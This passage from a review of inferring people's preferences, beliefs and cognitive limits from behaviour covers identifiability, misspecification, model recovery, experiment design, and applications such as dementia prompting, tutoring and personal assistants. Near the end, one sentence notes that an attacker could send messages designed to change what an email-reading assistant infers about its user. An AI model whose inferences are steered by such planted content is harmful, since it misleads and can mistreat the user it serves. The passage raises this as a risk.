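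One answer is that a reasonable explanation determines both the behaviour and how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. Unless a short program can calculate those shortfalls from the behaviour, the reasonable explanation must be longer than the degenerate ones. Whether such a program exists is in dispute, and the failure to find one so far is only weak evidence that none does.

The reversed explanation is a harder case. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so if the reversal took ten bits, the reversed explanation would be about a thousand times less probable than the original. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and another language could remove such a small difference or make the reversed explanation the shorter one.

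Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't determine what a person wants from behaviour alone, but they did not prove that the simplest explanation is wrong. They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about which aims are likely or what counts as approximately rational. An observer who uses the soft choice rule has already made one, because the rule excludes a chess player who is trying to lose. With enough such assumptions, an observer can infer the rest from data, but can't use the data to show that the assumptions are right.

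### When the assumed planning method is slightly wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies observers who do assume a planning method. It focuses on three common assumptions. The first is that the agent always acts optimally. The second is that it follows the soft choice rule, with values computed as if it will act optimally from then on. The third also uses the soft choice rule, but the values include a benefit from keeping the agent's future choices varied.

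For all three, they find that the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the inferred rewards in the environment where the agent acted, but that those rewards may not give good results in a new environment, as with the commuter after the park closed.

The assumption may also be wrong, which is called misspecification. The three standard assumptions tolerate some errors, but Skalse and Abate prove that even a small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a very large error in the rewards. For example, someone with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between about 37 points now and 100 points after 100 steps, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98, an error of about 1 per cent, will conclude that the later reward is worth about 276 points to that person, nearly three times its actual value.

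These results show how large the errors can be, but not how large they usually are. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and others in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Improving a model can help even if it never becomes fully correct. Another option is to learn the planning method from data, but Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt by Shah and others ran into significant practical difficulties.

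### Agents whose preferences change with delay

The POMDP models described so far mostly discount exponentially, so each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People often seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after *t* steps has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) explains the difference with the example of joining a gym.

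Joining is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. Going home is worth 0, whether or not the person has joined. With *k* = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile from home, because −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has joined, exercising is the next step and is no longer discounted, so continuing is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home looks better.

What the person does next depends on how they handle this reversal. Someone who sticks to the original plan joins and exercises, someone who doesn't foresee the reversal joins but then goes home, and someone who foresees it never joins. All three have the same rewards and discounting, so an observer who sees only one of these patterns could easily mistake a way of handling temptation for a like or dislike of exercise. An observer who assumes exponential discounting has particular trouble with the person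 who joins and then goes home, because the observer can explain paying for nothing only as a random error or a sign that the person enjoys joining.

Even an observer who knows exactly how the person discounts and handles the reversal can't fully recover the rewards. The table adds a second set of rewards to the gym example.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
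| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Going home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −30 |

The second set subtracts 30 from both options after joining, which doesn't change the choice between them. At home, the hyperbolic weight of 1/2 reduces this loss to 15, which the second set offsets by adding 15 to joining. A person therefore acts the same way with either set, whether or not they foresee the reversal.

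Suppose an adviser uses exponential discounting with a discount factor of 0.9 to recommend what is best for this person. With the first set, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 30 = 8.9, so the person should join. With the second set, the same plan is worth 14 − 0.9 × 46 + 0.81 × 30 = −3.1, so the person should stay at home. The adviser cannot tell from the person's behaviour which recommendation is right.

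Skalse and Abate prove that the problem arises in every task that ends within a fixed number of steps and lets the agent influence which states it reaches, unless both forms of discounting give the same weight to a delay of one step. For any rewards the person might have, other rewards produce the same behaviour but have a different best policy under exponential discounting, so an observer could not identify the person's own rewards even from unlimited observations of the same task.

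## How to test an inferred pattern and rule out rivals

Some ambiguities remain however long an observer watches, but the observer can find out which ones affect a particular study. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) recommend simulating agents before collecting any data, to check that the method gives the right answer when its assumptions hold. After collecting the data, the observer can check whether the fitted model predicts new choices and whether it behaves like the agents it describes.

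### Recovering known settings

In parameter recovery, the observer simulates agents with known parameters, fits the model to their behaviour, and compares the estimates with the known values. Like Wu and colleagues' forager, each simulated POMDP agent needs two sets of parameters, the true ones for the task and the ones the agent assumes. In *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, for example, an agent that is too afraid of cooking with dirty hands assumes a higher penalty for sickness than the true one.

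Some of a model's parameters may be recoverable when others are not. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* simulated 1,000 agents, with settings and noise based on real participants. The correlations between true and estimated values were 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04 for the model's three scaling parameters, so an estimate of the third contains almost no information about the agent.

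Recovery may also work only for some parameter values. Wilson and Collins simulated learners who chose 1,000 times between two slot machines, which paid out 20 and 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the inverse temperature best when its true value was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, their estimates of the learning rate also got worse. They also advise checking whether the estimates of two parameters are correlated when the true values are not, because such a correlation means one parameter can compensate for the other. In the guessing game with one cue per round, this check would have shown that trust and stakes would be confused before anyone collected data.

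Good recovery shows that the planned data are sufficient to estimate the settings of an agent in the model family. The test assumes that the family is right, so it cannot detect misspecification. Wilson and Collins simulated learners who also preferred one side, and fitting a model without this preference gave poor estimates of their other settings. A researcher who had left the preference out of both the model and the simulations would have seen no problem. *As One and Many* fits a single-agent POMDP to a simulated group in which some members observe, others decide, and one combines the decisions. The model can still be fitted, although no single planner produced the behaviour.

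A stricter version of the test includes simulated agents that lack the supposed pattern. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines how far ahead people plan when crossing a simulated road. Its model has four planners, which add up rewards over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and a neural network that weights them according to the situation. In simulated agents, the method recovered how much planning depth changed near a vehicle (a rank correlation of 0.90), but it was less accurate about how much depth varied between situations in general (0.59).

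Kim and colleagues then simulated agents whose mixture of depths was the same in every situation, so the true variability was zero. The method still estimated a median variability of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for agents whose depth did vary. This weakens one of their findings, that planning depth varied less in more anxious participants (a correlation of −0.295). When each control agent was given one participant's overall mixture of depths, the agents' estimated variability still had a correlation of −0.24 with the participants' anxiety. The finding could therefore reflect how far ahead anxious people plan overall rather than how they adapt to the situation.

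### Recovering the right model

Model recovery applies the same idea to rival explanations. The observer simulates agents from each rival model, fits every model to every simulated dataset, and records which model scores best on each dataset.

Wilson and Collins did this with five models of the slot machine task. One chose at random, one repeated wins and switched after losses, one learned the value of each machine, and one tended to repeat its recent choices regardless of reward. The fifth combined learning with repetition. The Bayesian information criterion always selected the random model for data that model had generated, but it selected the combined model for that model's data only 30 per cent of the time. The combined model has four parameters, and with 1,000 choices each extra parameter has to improve the log-likelihood by about 3.5 for the criterion to favour including it.

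An observer with real data knows which model won and wants to know which one produced the data. If the models are equally probable to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(X produced the data | X won) = P(X wins | X produced the data) ÷ Σ P(X wins | Y produced the data)

where the sum runs over all the models Y, including X. For the random model this is 1 ÷ 1.85, or 54 per cent, because it also won on many datasets from the other models. For the combined model it is 0.30 ÷ 0.31, or 97 per cent, because it hardly ever won on data from another model. A win for the combined model is therefore strong evidence for it, even though the test usually misses it.

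These percentages depend on the simulated agents' parameters. When Wilson and Collins raised every inverse temperature by 1, which made the agents less random, the models became much easier to tell apart. The simulated agents should therefore be about as noisy as the real ones.

*How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports that, with 200 simulated datasets, its model comparison identified the right model with a probability of essentially 1 in every case. The correlations between the true and recovered values of the best model's two parameters were 0.948 and 0.996. This shows that the rival models make clearly different predictions in that task. But the comparison would have ranked one model best even if people were using a strategy that none of the models described.

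### Predicting choices left out of the fit

Wilson and Collins give an extreme example of a model that is too flexible. It has one parameter for each choice, set to the choice the person made, so it fits the data perfectly but cannot predict new choices. Testing a model on choices it was not fitted to reveals this problem.

Kim and colleagues fitted their models to 52 people's crossings on some of the game's 40 maps and tested them on the other eight.

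| Model | Actions predicted correctly on new maps |
|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning, with no limit on planning | 54.9% |
| One planner that looks five steps ahead | 61.0% |
| Four planners, with the same weights throughout each crossing | 61.7% |
| Four planners, with weights that depend on the situation | 64.7% |
| Direct imitation, with no rewards or planning | 68.9% |

The two models with four planners have the same number of parameters, so the 3-point difference between them is evidence that the situation matters. But direct imitation did even better. Although it doesn't explain the behaviour, its success shows that people's actions have regularities the planning models don't capture.

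The test used new maps but the same people and game, so it does not show that the model would work elsewhere. Accurate prediction also does not guarantee that the inferred traits are right. Kim and colleagues tried a version of the situation-dependent model that stopped fitting early to avoid overfitting. It gave the held-out actions a slightly higher likelihood, but its correlation between anxiety and variability was only −0.08. They had chosen the length of fitting for the main version partly because it gave more consistent estimates across training runs. The correlation with anxiety therefore depends heavily on how long the model is fitted, and the version with better predictions gives little support for it.

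### Simulating the fitted model

In tests on held-out data, the model usually predicts each action from what the person did up to that point. A model can do well at this and still behave quite differently from the person when it must continue from its own earlier choices.

Wilson and Collins describe an example by Palminteri and others in which the better of two options sometimes became the worse one, and a simulated learner adapted to these changes. The learner often chose the same option many times in a row, so a model that only repeated recent choices fitted its behaviour better than one that repeated a choice after a win and switched after a loss. But the repeating model does not use rewards, so in simulation it never adapted to a change, and it cannot explain how the learner did. The other model's worse fit suggests that it is incomplete too.

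Kim and colleagues used their fitted models to simulate road crossings on the held-out maps. Agents from the standard method stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than participants. The situation-dependent model reduced this gap to 4.9 points. Its success rate still differed from each participant's by 17.8 points on average, compared with 28.0 for the standard method.

Comparing models only on how often they take each action can hide large errors. A simple rule based on how soon a car would arrive matched the frequency of each action slightly better than the situation-dependent model did, with an average error of 2.8 points instead of 3.3. But the rule's success rate was off by 51.4 points because it took actions at the wrong times.

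A model that passes the test can produce the observed behaviour, but rival models may produce it too. For example, the two foragers that Shahidi and colleagues simulated divided their presses the same way for different reasons. The most useful behaviour to check is one that the rival models would not produce.

### Choosing environments that reveal rewards

If rival models predict the same actions in a task, the observer needs a different task to tell them apart. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) analyses how much an experimenter can learn about an agent's rewards by watching it in several chosen environments. The analysis ignores differences that could never affect behaviour, such as doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each. The other ambiguities arise because one environment does not test every preference, and observing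 the agent in further environments can remove them.

If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, a short procedure is enough:

1. Arrange the states in pairs, and let the agent either stay in one state or move to the other. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers, so each new environment halves the number of candidates for the best state.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
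3. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is almost indifferent.

Suppose the worst state is worth 0 to the agent, the best is worth 1 and a third is worth 0.3. Offered a choice between the third state and a gamble between the best and worst, the agent takes the gamble when the chance of the best state is 50 per cent, refuses it at 25 per cent and takes it at 37.5 per cent. Each choice halves the range of possible values for the third state. The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. With 100 states and a maximum error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

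The result holds only if the agent always acts optimally, has the same rewards in every environment, and knows how each environment works. The rewards must depend only on the state and must not all be equal. The experimenter must also see what the agent would do in every state, not just along one route. If the agent misjudged the odds of the gambles, an experimenter using the procedure would mistake its wrong beliefs for preferences.

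Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. In each round, they searched for the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. The best result from a single maze had an error above 5. These simulated agents also acted optimally, and the experimenter saw their full policies.

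### Choosing the next trial

The same approach can help with beliefs, limits and strategies. A common measure of how useful a task would be is its expected information gain:

gain = H(θ) − average of H(θ | data)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the observer is about the settings θ. The average is over the data the candidate models are expected to produce. A task has zero gain if all the candidates act alike in it.

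*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to a planning game much like the one with the spider, played on branching trees of different depths. The simulated players planned one, two or three steps ahead. The method identified the right planning depth a third of the time on a tree two levels deep, which is no better than chance, and 72 per cent of the time on a tree six levels deep.

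Recovery figures for one kind of agent can mislead unless the figures for the other kinds appear beside them. When Dubey and colleagues also inferred memory capacity, the smallest tree identified one of the six kinds of player perfectly, but its accuracy across all six was one in six and it provided almost no information. A program that gave the same answer every time would get the same scores, so the perfect score probably reflects how their program broke ties. Dubey and colleagues instead suggest that simple strategies are easy to recognise in small environments.

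Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, 2024) tested optimised designs on people as well as in simulations. They chose the payout probabilities of slot machines to distinguish between three models of how people balance trying new options against using the best one so far. The optimised experiments identified the right model more reliably than designs common in the literature, and gave more precise estimates of the models' parameters.

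Valentin and colleagues fixed the design before the experiment began. In an adaptive experiment, the computer instead updates its posterior after each response and chooses the next trial. *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes the usual Bayesian version, which always picks the trial with the highest expected information gain. This takes fewer trials because the computer skips those whose results it can already predict.

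All these calculations rely on the candidate models, so a trial that separates them well may reveal little about an agent that fits none of them. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, look instead for tasks where the current model is likely to fail. Each of their 1,400 participants predicted a sequence of 50 binary outcomes. The researchers trained a neural network on people's predictions, then searched for the kind of sequence on which the network would do worst compared with an ideal learner. They tested 100 new people on it, retrained the network, and repeated the process.

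People did better on each new task than the network had predicted, so they were doing something the network had not yet learned. The search began with independent outcomes, then moved on to regular alternation, rare changes and occasional exceptions. By the sixth task it was returning to earlier kinds of task. The resulting network had a smaller worst-case error on held-out tasks than networks trained on random tasks. That comparison may favour the method, because the other networks' held-out tasks included those the method had chosen for being difficult. But the method's network also matched people more closely on two new sequences than a comparison network trained on more data.

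### Adding other measurements

Models that predict the same choices may predict different response times. In evidence accumulation models, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, then responds. Suppose the evidence grows by *v* per second on average, its random variation has a variance of 1 per second, and the two responses have thresholds at *a* and −*a*. Then

probability of a correct response = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2av))

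average decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av)

Someone with good evidence and a low threshold (*v* = 1, *a* = 1) and someone with poor evidence and a high threshold (*v* = 0.5, *a* = 2) are both correct 88 per cent of the time, but the first takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second takes 3.05. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* describes how researchers use this difference. They fit one version of the model in which the threshold varies between conditions and another in which the rate of evidence varies, and see which explains the data better.

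Eye movements and clicks show what information a person looks for. Someone searching the bedroom again for a lost phone might look over the whole room if they have forgotten the first search, but go straight to the blankets if they remember it and doubt its result. The observer can fit the model to these measurements or hold them back to test it. Holding them back gives a stronger check because the model was not fitted to them.

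Stated beliefs can be even more direct evidence. In the guessing game, single cues could not distinguish an agent who trusts the cues from one who trusts them less but cares more about winning. If people's stated confidence reflected their beliefs with a typical error of 10 percentage points, two reports would be enough on average to favor the correct explanation by 20 to 1.

In *Building momentum*, participants reported their current goal every third round, and the researchers fitted their model to the reports and actions together. *The value of confidence* likewise fits a model to choices and confidence ratings together. People may report something other than what guided their actions, or form an opinion only because someone asked. One check is whether the reports help predict actions in rounds where nobody asked.

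The observer can also change what the agent is told. Suppose the observer tells both agents in the guessing game that the cues are right 80 per cent of the time, and both believe it. The agent who already believed this still follows a cue 77 per cent of the time. The agent who distrusted the cues but cares more about winning goes from 77 to 97 per cent. About ten rounds would be enough to tell them apart. If neither changes, the observer should ask whether they believed the announcement before concluding that both already trusted the cues.

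Kim and colleagues similarly propose testing their estimates of planning depth by putting people under time pressure. If the estimates reflect how far ahead people plan, the estimates should fall. But hurried people may also make more random errors, and Kim and colleagues note that a change in randomness near vehicles could shift the estimates even if planning depth stayed the same. The model would therefore have to let depth and randomness vary separately.

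## Use with people in teaching, health and everyday software

Tutoring programs, screening tests and software assistants also infer the causes of people's actions, and these inferences affect how those people are treated. Many of these systems, including the memory assistant in *More Than Irrational*, have helped only simulated users. Trials with real people have found some benefits, but most were small. The systems usually inferred one thing about a person, such as a goal, rather than a full set of beliefs, goals and limits.

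### Choices and effort in a cognitive screening test

In the Hong Kong Grocery Shopping Dialog Task, a screening test for cognitive disorders, an older person tells an assessor how to move a figure around a supermarket to collect the ingredients for a dish. Two people may choose the same route, but one may give brief directions while the other hesitates, talks at length or needs help. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted a factorised inverse decision model to 400 people, with separate parameters for each person's choices and effort.

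A language model first turned each transcript into moves on a grid. The researchers checked 20 of the results by hand and found 19 consistent with the transcript. They then computed the value Q(s, a) of every action, using the same rewards for everyone, such as 1 for buying an item on the list and −0.02 for each move. The soft choice rule gives the probability of each choice, with a separate inverse temperature η for each person. If there are only two turns to choose from and one is worth 0.1 more than the other, someone with an η of 20 makes the better turn 88 per cent of the time, and someone with an η of 5 makes it 62 per cent.

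Four more parameters describe how long the person speaks, how many written characters their words take up, how many turns the conversation takes, and how long they pause. Each compares the person with what is typical for directions covering the same number of moves. The log-likelihood is

Σ log P(a | s, η) + Σ log F(e | s, a, θ)

where *e* is the observed effort, F is its probability, and θ stands for the four effort parameters. Only the first sum contains η and only the second contains θ, so talking a lot does not lower a person's η.

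Kang and colleagues tested parameter recovery by simulating shoppers and varying the five parameters independently. When a parameter changed by one standard deviation, its estimate changed by 0.70 to 0.97 standard deviations, and the other estimates hardly changed. This held even when 30 per cent of the effort data were missing.

The researchers then simulated pairs of shoppers who made the same number of moves. In each pair, one shopper chose more consistently than the other and gave directions in stretches about twice as long. They adjusted the simulations so that total speech, turns and pauses were the same on average for both kinds of shopper. They used the AUC to measure how well different statistics separated the two kinds. The AUC is the probability that a statistic ranks a random shopper of one kind above a random shopper of the other, so chance is 0.5. The totals scored 0.502 and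 the totals per move 0.503. The choice parameter scored 0.929, the effort parameters 0.989, and all five parameters together 0.996.

This shows that totals can hide a real difference, but the model had an advantage because it had also generated the data. One group put the same total effort into half as many stretches, so a simpler statistic, the average effort per stretch, would probably have separated the groups without a decision model. The estimates for individual shoppers were only moderately accurate, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.74 for the five parameters.

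In the real data, the model could identify the moves that were most surprising for each person. Moves that started a detour made up 4.9 per cent of all moves, but 29.2 per cent of the most surprising tenth. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the shop's layout determines both the value of a move and whether it counts as a detour.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the parameters help detect cognitive disorders (mild impairment or worse). They trained a simple classifier on 332 people and tested it on the other 68. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of impaired people classified correctly and the percentage of unimpaired people classified correctly. MacBERT is a language model that processes the participant's words.

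| Information used | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, 68 held-out people | Balanced accuracy, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 0.621 | 0.629 | 62.2% |
| Five model parameters | 0.704 | 0.668 | 64.7% |
| Test score and parameters | 0.727 | 0.714 | 68.6% |
| MacBERT | 0.659 | 0.674 | 66.6% |
| MacBERT and parameters | 0.726 | 0.749 | 72.2% |

Adding the parameters improved every classifier the researchers tried on this task, so the parameters contain information that the score and the words do not. The exact figures are less certain because, with 68 people in the test, a handful of cases can make a large difference. When the researchers also separated mild from major disorders, the test score and parameters together reached a balanced accuracy of 71.7 per cent on the held-out people but only 48.2 per cent in cross-validation.

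The model is a fully observed decision process, so it assumes the person always knows where the figure is and what remains to be done. It doesn't represent beliefs, and it assumes everyone has the same aims. One participant with a major disorder directed the figure past the meat section without buying the meat. This choice is unlikely under the model. The participant may have forgotten the meat, failed to notice the section, believed the meat was already in the basket, or intended to come back for it. Each of these would lower η in the same way. A POMDP could represent the first three as different beliefs, although the route alone might not distinguish them.

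### Grouping students by how they learn

Gao, Zeng and Pan (2024), in *Inducing Individual Students' Learning Strategies through Homomorphic POMDPs*, use a POMDP in which the tutoring program, rather than the student, does the planning. The hidden state is the list of concepts the student has mastered. Each action is a question, and the observation is whether the student answers correctly. The program chooses questions to help the student master as many concepts as possible.

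Because students learn differently, Gao and colleagues use several POMDPs with the same states, actions and cues, which they call homomorphic. The probability that a student answers correctly, given what they know, is also the same in every model. Otherwise, "mastered" could mean being right 80 per cent of the time in one model and 70 per cent in another. The models differ only in their transition probabilities, which describe how practice changes what a student knows. The groups of students therefore reflect how they progress. The "learning strategies" in the paper's title are the sequences of questions that the program recommends.

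Expectation-maximisation estimates the models and groups the students at the same time. It computes the probability of each student's answers under each model and divides the student's membership among the models in proportion to these probabilities. It then re-estimates every model from its weighted members. Suppose a student starts without knowing a concept, and answers correctly 20 per cent of the time before mastering it and 80 per cent afterwards. Each question leads to mastery with probability 0.5 in one model and 0.1 in the other. A student who answers wrong, right, right has a membership of 0.77 in the faster model and 0.23 in the slower one.

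Gao and colleagues also assume that students do not immediately forget what they have mastered. This makes estimation easier, but a student who does forget will look like someone who slipped or had not yet learned the concept.

They tested the method on answer records from an American tutoring system (the three ASSIST datasets) and from Chinese middle schools (Quanlang). The table compares a single POMDP with three groups. The last two columns come from 10,000 simulated students who each answered ten questions.

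| Dataset | Concepts | Next answer predicted, one model | Next answer predicted, three groups | Concepts mastered, one model | Concepts mastered, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSIST1 | 3 | 69.2% | 70.9% | 2.14 | 2.53 |
| ASSIST2 | 7 | 71.3% | 71.6% | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| ASSIST3 | 6 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Quanlang1 | 5 | 72.9% | 73.7% | 3.21 | 4.02 |

The published total for ASSIST1 is 2.83, but the figures for the separate concepts add up to 2.53, and 2.53 also matches the published significance test.

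The improvements in prediction are small, perhaps because the records contain only about 6 to 10 answers per student, which is little evidence for placing an individual in a group. The larger gains are in simulated learning, and only in two of the four datasets. No real student followed the recommended questions, so the study does not show that grouping students helps them learn.

Other work has measured benefits for real learners. In the process-tracing experiment with the spider's web, feedback on people's planning changed how they planned. *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) describes a robot tutor that responded when students avoided asking for help or asked too often. Over four sessions, these habits declined and test scores improved compared with a control system. The robot responded to visible habits, so it did not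 have to infer whether a student avoided help out of pride, shyness or overconfidence.

### Prompting people with dementia

People with dementia often lose track of the steps in a familiar task. *The development of an adaptive upper-limb stroke rehabilitation robotic system* describes a POMDP that guides them through washing their hands. A camera above the sink tracks the hands and towel, and the system uses this to estimate how far the person has got. It can then wait, give a spoken or visual prompt, or call a caregiver.

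*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* tested whether a prompting system makes people less dependent on caregivers. The review *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* reports that, with the system, six people with dementia completed 11 per cent more steps on their own and had 60 per cent fewer interactions with caregivers.

These outcomes are useful, but six people are too few to show how widely the system would help. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* cites a recent review that could not draw general conclusions about prompting technology because many studies were very small and had no control group. Hand-washing is also a favourable case for inference because the steps are few and visible, and the system can offer a useful prompt without knowing why the person stopped.

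### Menus, keyboards and toolbars

Interface designers have used models of cognitive limits to predict how people search and type. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) estimates users' characteristics from click times, as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski did for menu search, whereas an earlier version of the model mostly took them from the literature. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) models how people divide their attention between typing, proofreading and checking suggested words. A designer can use it to simulate how typists would adapt to a different keyboard before building it.

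A rough model of the user can improve predictions when data are scarce but worsen them when there are more data. *Differentiable User Models* (2022) tested a menu-search model that sent about 35 per cent of eye movements to the wrong place. Training on its simulations helped when data from fewer than 200 users were available and reduced accuracy above that number. The users in this test appear to have been simulated with the correct model, so the threshold may be different for real people.

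In *MARLUI*, Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) trained an adaptive toolbar entirely on a simulated user modelled with a POMDP. The toolbar had no access to the user's goal, so it used the user's earlier clicks to choose which items to show. Twelve people then used it in virtual reality to change a game character's clothes and accessories to match a target. They needed an average of 4.23 actions per task, compared with 6.19 with a fixed menu. With two methods that learned from over 3,000 recorded human interactions, they needed 4.40 and 4.12, so the simulated user was an adequate substitute for those recordings.

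The adaptive toolbar did not save time. People took 12.8 seconds per task with it and 12.6 seconds with the fixed menu, a difference that was not statistically significant. Langerak and colleagues suggest that people had learned where items were in the fixed menu. Their simulated user did not benefit from familiarity, so the simulation did not reward the toolbar for keeping items in the same place.

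### Robots and building partners

A robot working with someone can treat that person's "type" as the hidden part of a POMDP. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014), the type is what the person prefers the robot to do. The robot learns a reward function for each type from demonstrations by human teams, then infers the type of a new partner as they work. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the type is how willing the person is to change their approach. A robot helping to carry a table can follow the person's preferred direction or guide them towards another.

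Suppose adaptable people accept the robot's direction 70 per cent of the time and stubborn people 10 per cent. If the robot starts by treating both types as equally likely and the person refuses twice, the probability that the person is adaptable falls to 0.10, so the robot should probably give way. But the person might have refused because they could see an obstacle, and a robot that considers only adaptability would mistake that refusal for stubbornness.

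In an online experiment, *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) compared robots that ignored the person's goal, learned it when the person reached it, or predicted it beforehand. Inferring goals improved both the team's performance and people's opinion of the robot. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) shows that a robot can fail when its model of the person is too narrow. One robot had planned for only a few high-quality human actions, and it got stuck in a loop when a player made a mistake and went back to fix it. No player chose that robot when asked which of three they were comfortable with.

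*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests goal inference on a much larger problem. An assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's next action. If the assistant builds the walls too high and the person removes one block, the assistant can infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

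Training the assistant required a realistic model of people. Models that only planned well were poor at predicting real builders, and completed 96 to 97 per cent of a house in five minutes, whereas people completed 42 per cent. A model that combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play completed 44 per cent.

People who built with the resulting assistant needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This is good evidence that inferring goals can help real people. Every player had an exact plan on the screen, though, and people who are still deciding what they want would be harder to help.

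### Assistants that learn from everyday computer use

Recent assistants try to infer a person's habits and interests from whatever they do on a computer. They mostly rely on language models and do not compute how a POMDP agent would act. The system in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) writes statements about the user, for example that they are often distracted by recipes. It gives each statement a confidence score and revises the statements as new evidence arrives.

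Eighteen people gave the system 200 emails each and judged 76 per cent of its statements correct. Five others let it observe their screens for five days and judged 79 per cent correct. The system's confidence scores were less reliable. The researchers measured them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on emails but 0.28 on screens, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 50 per cent.

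*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on when to offer help. Its assistant, Coco, observes the screen and learns from whether the user accepts its suggestions. Ten people used Coco for a week, and its F1 score, which penalizes both missed opportunities and unwanted suggestions, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The researchers counted a missed opportunity only when someone asked for help that Coco had not offered. If a user accepts ten suggestions, rejects ten and makes ten requests, the F1 score is 0.50. If the user stops making requests, the score rises to 0.67 even though the suggestions are no better. A comparison group using a version of Coco that did not learn would have shown how much of the increase came from learning.

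Predicting exactly what someone will do next remains difficult. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a model on long records of computer use. Another language model judged 17.1 per cent of its predictions to be well aligned with what the user did. *Beyond the Click* (2026) adds inferred mental states to records of searching and film viewing. The inferred states improved predictions by up to 6.6 per cent for films, where the recorded actions reveal little. For web searches, clicks already predicted behaviour well, leaving almost no room for improvement. Better predictions show that the inferred states are informative, but not that users were actually in those states.

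In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) infer beliefs more directly. In their simulation, someone comes home after many objects have moved. A robot follows the person, works out which objects the person has had in view, and updates its estimate of where the person thinks everything is. The estimates were off by about 0.36 metres per object on average. But the simulated person noticed and remembered everything in view, as the robot assumed, whereas real people can look straight at a lost phone and miss it. Kolb and colleagues note that nobody has collected data on what real people know about their surroundings in a typical home or workplace, so researchers cannot yet check such estimates properly.

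### What a wrong inference costs

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) warns that an assistant that misjudges someone's preferences may offer help that is badly timed, intrusive or unsuitable. How confident the assistant should be before offering help depends on the benefit, B, if the help is needed and the harm, C, if it is not. Offering help is worthwhile when the probability that it is needed exceeds C ÷ (B + C). A reminder that saves a minute when needed and wastes five seconds otherwise is worthwhile above a probability of about 8 per cent. If an unneeded reminder also breaks the person's concentration for a minute, the threshold rises to 52 per cent.

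A system that learns to help more often can also give more unwanted help. In tests with simulated users, one version of Coco improved its F1 score from 0.19 to 0.48, but its false alarm rate rose from 5 to 25 per cent.

Errors are more serious when the inference concerns someone's health. Suppose 1,000 people take the shopping test and 200 of them have a cognitive disorder. A classifier that classifies 72 per cent of each group correctly would identify 144 of the 200 and miss 56. It would also flag 224 healthy people, who would make up about 61 per cent of everyone flagged. Being flagged might justify a proper examination, but not a diagnosis or a decision about whether someone can live alone.

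Some errors come from evidence that has little to do with the person. One participant in the email study found that the system had inferred their interests from a phishing message with fairly high confidence. An attacker could exploit this by sending messages designed to change what an assistant infers about its user.

### Differences between groups

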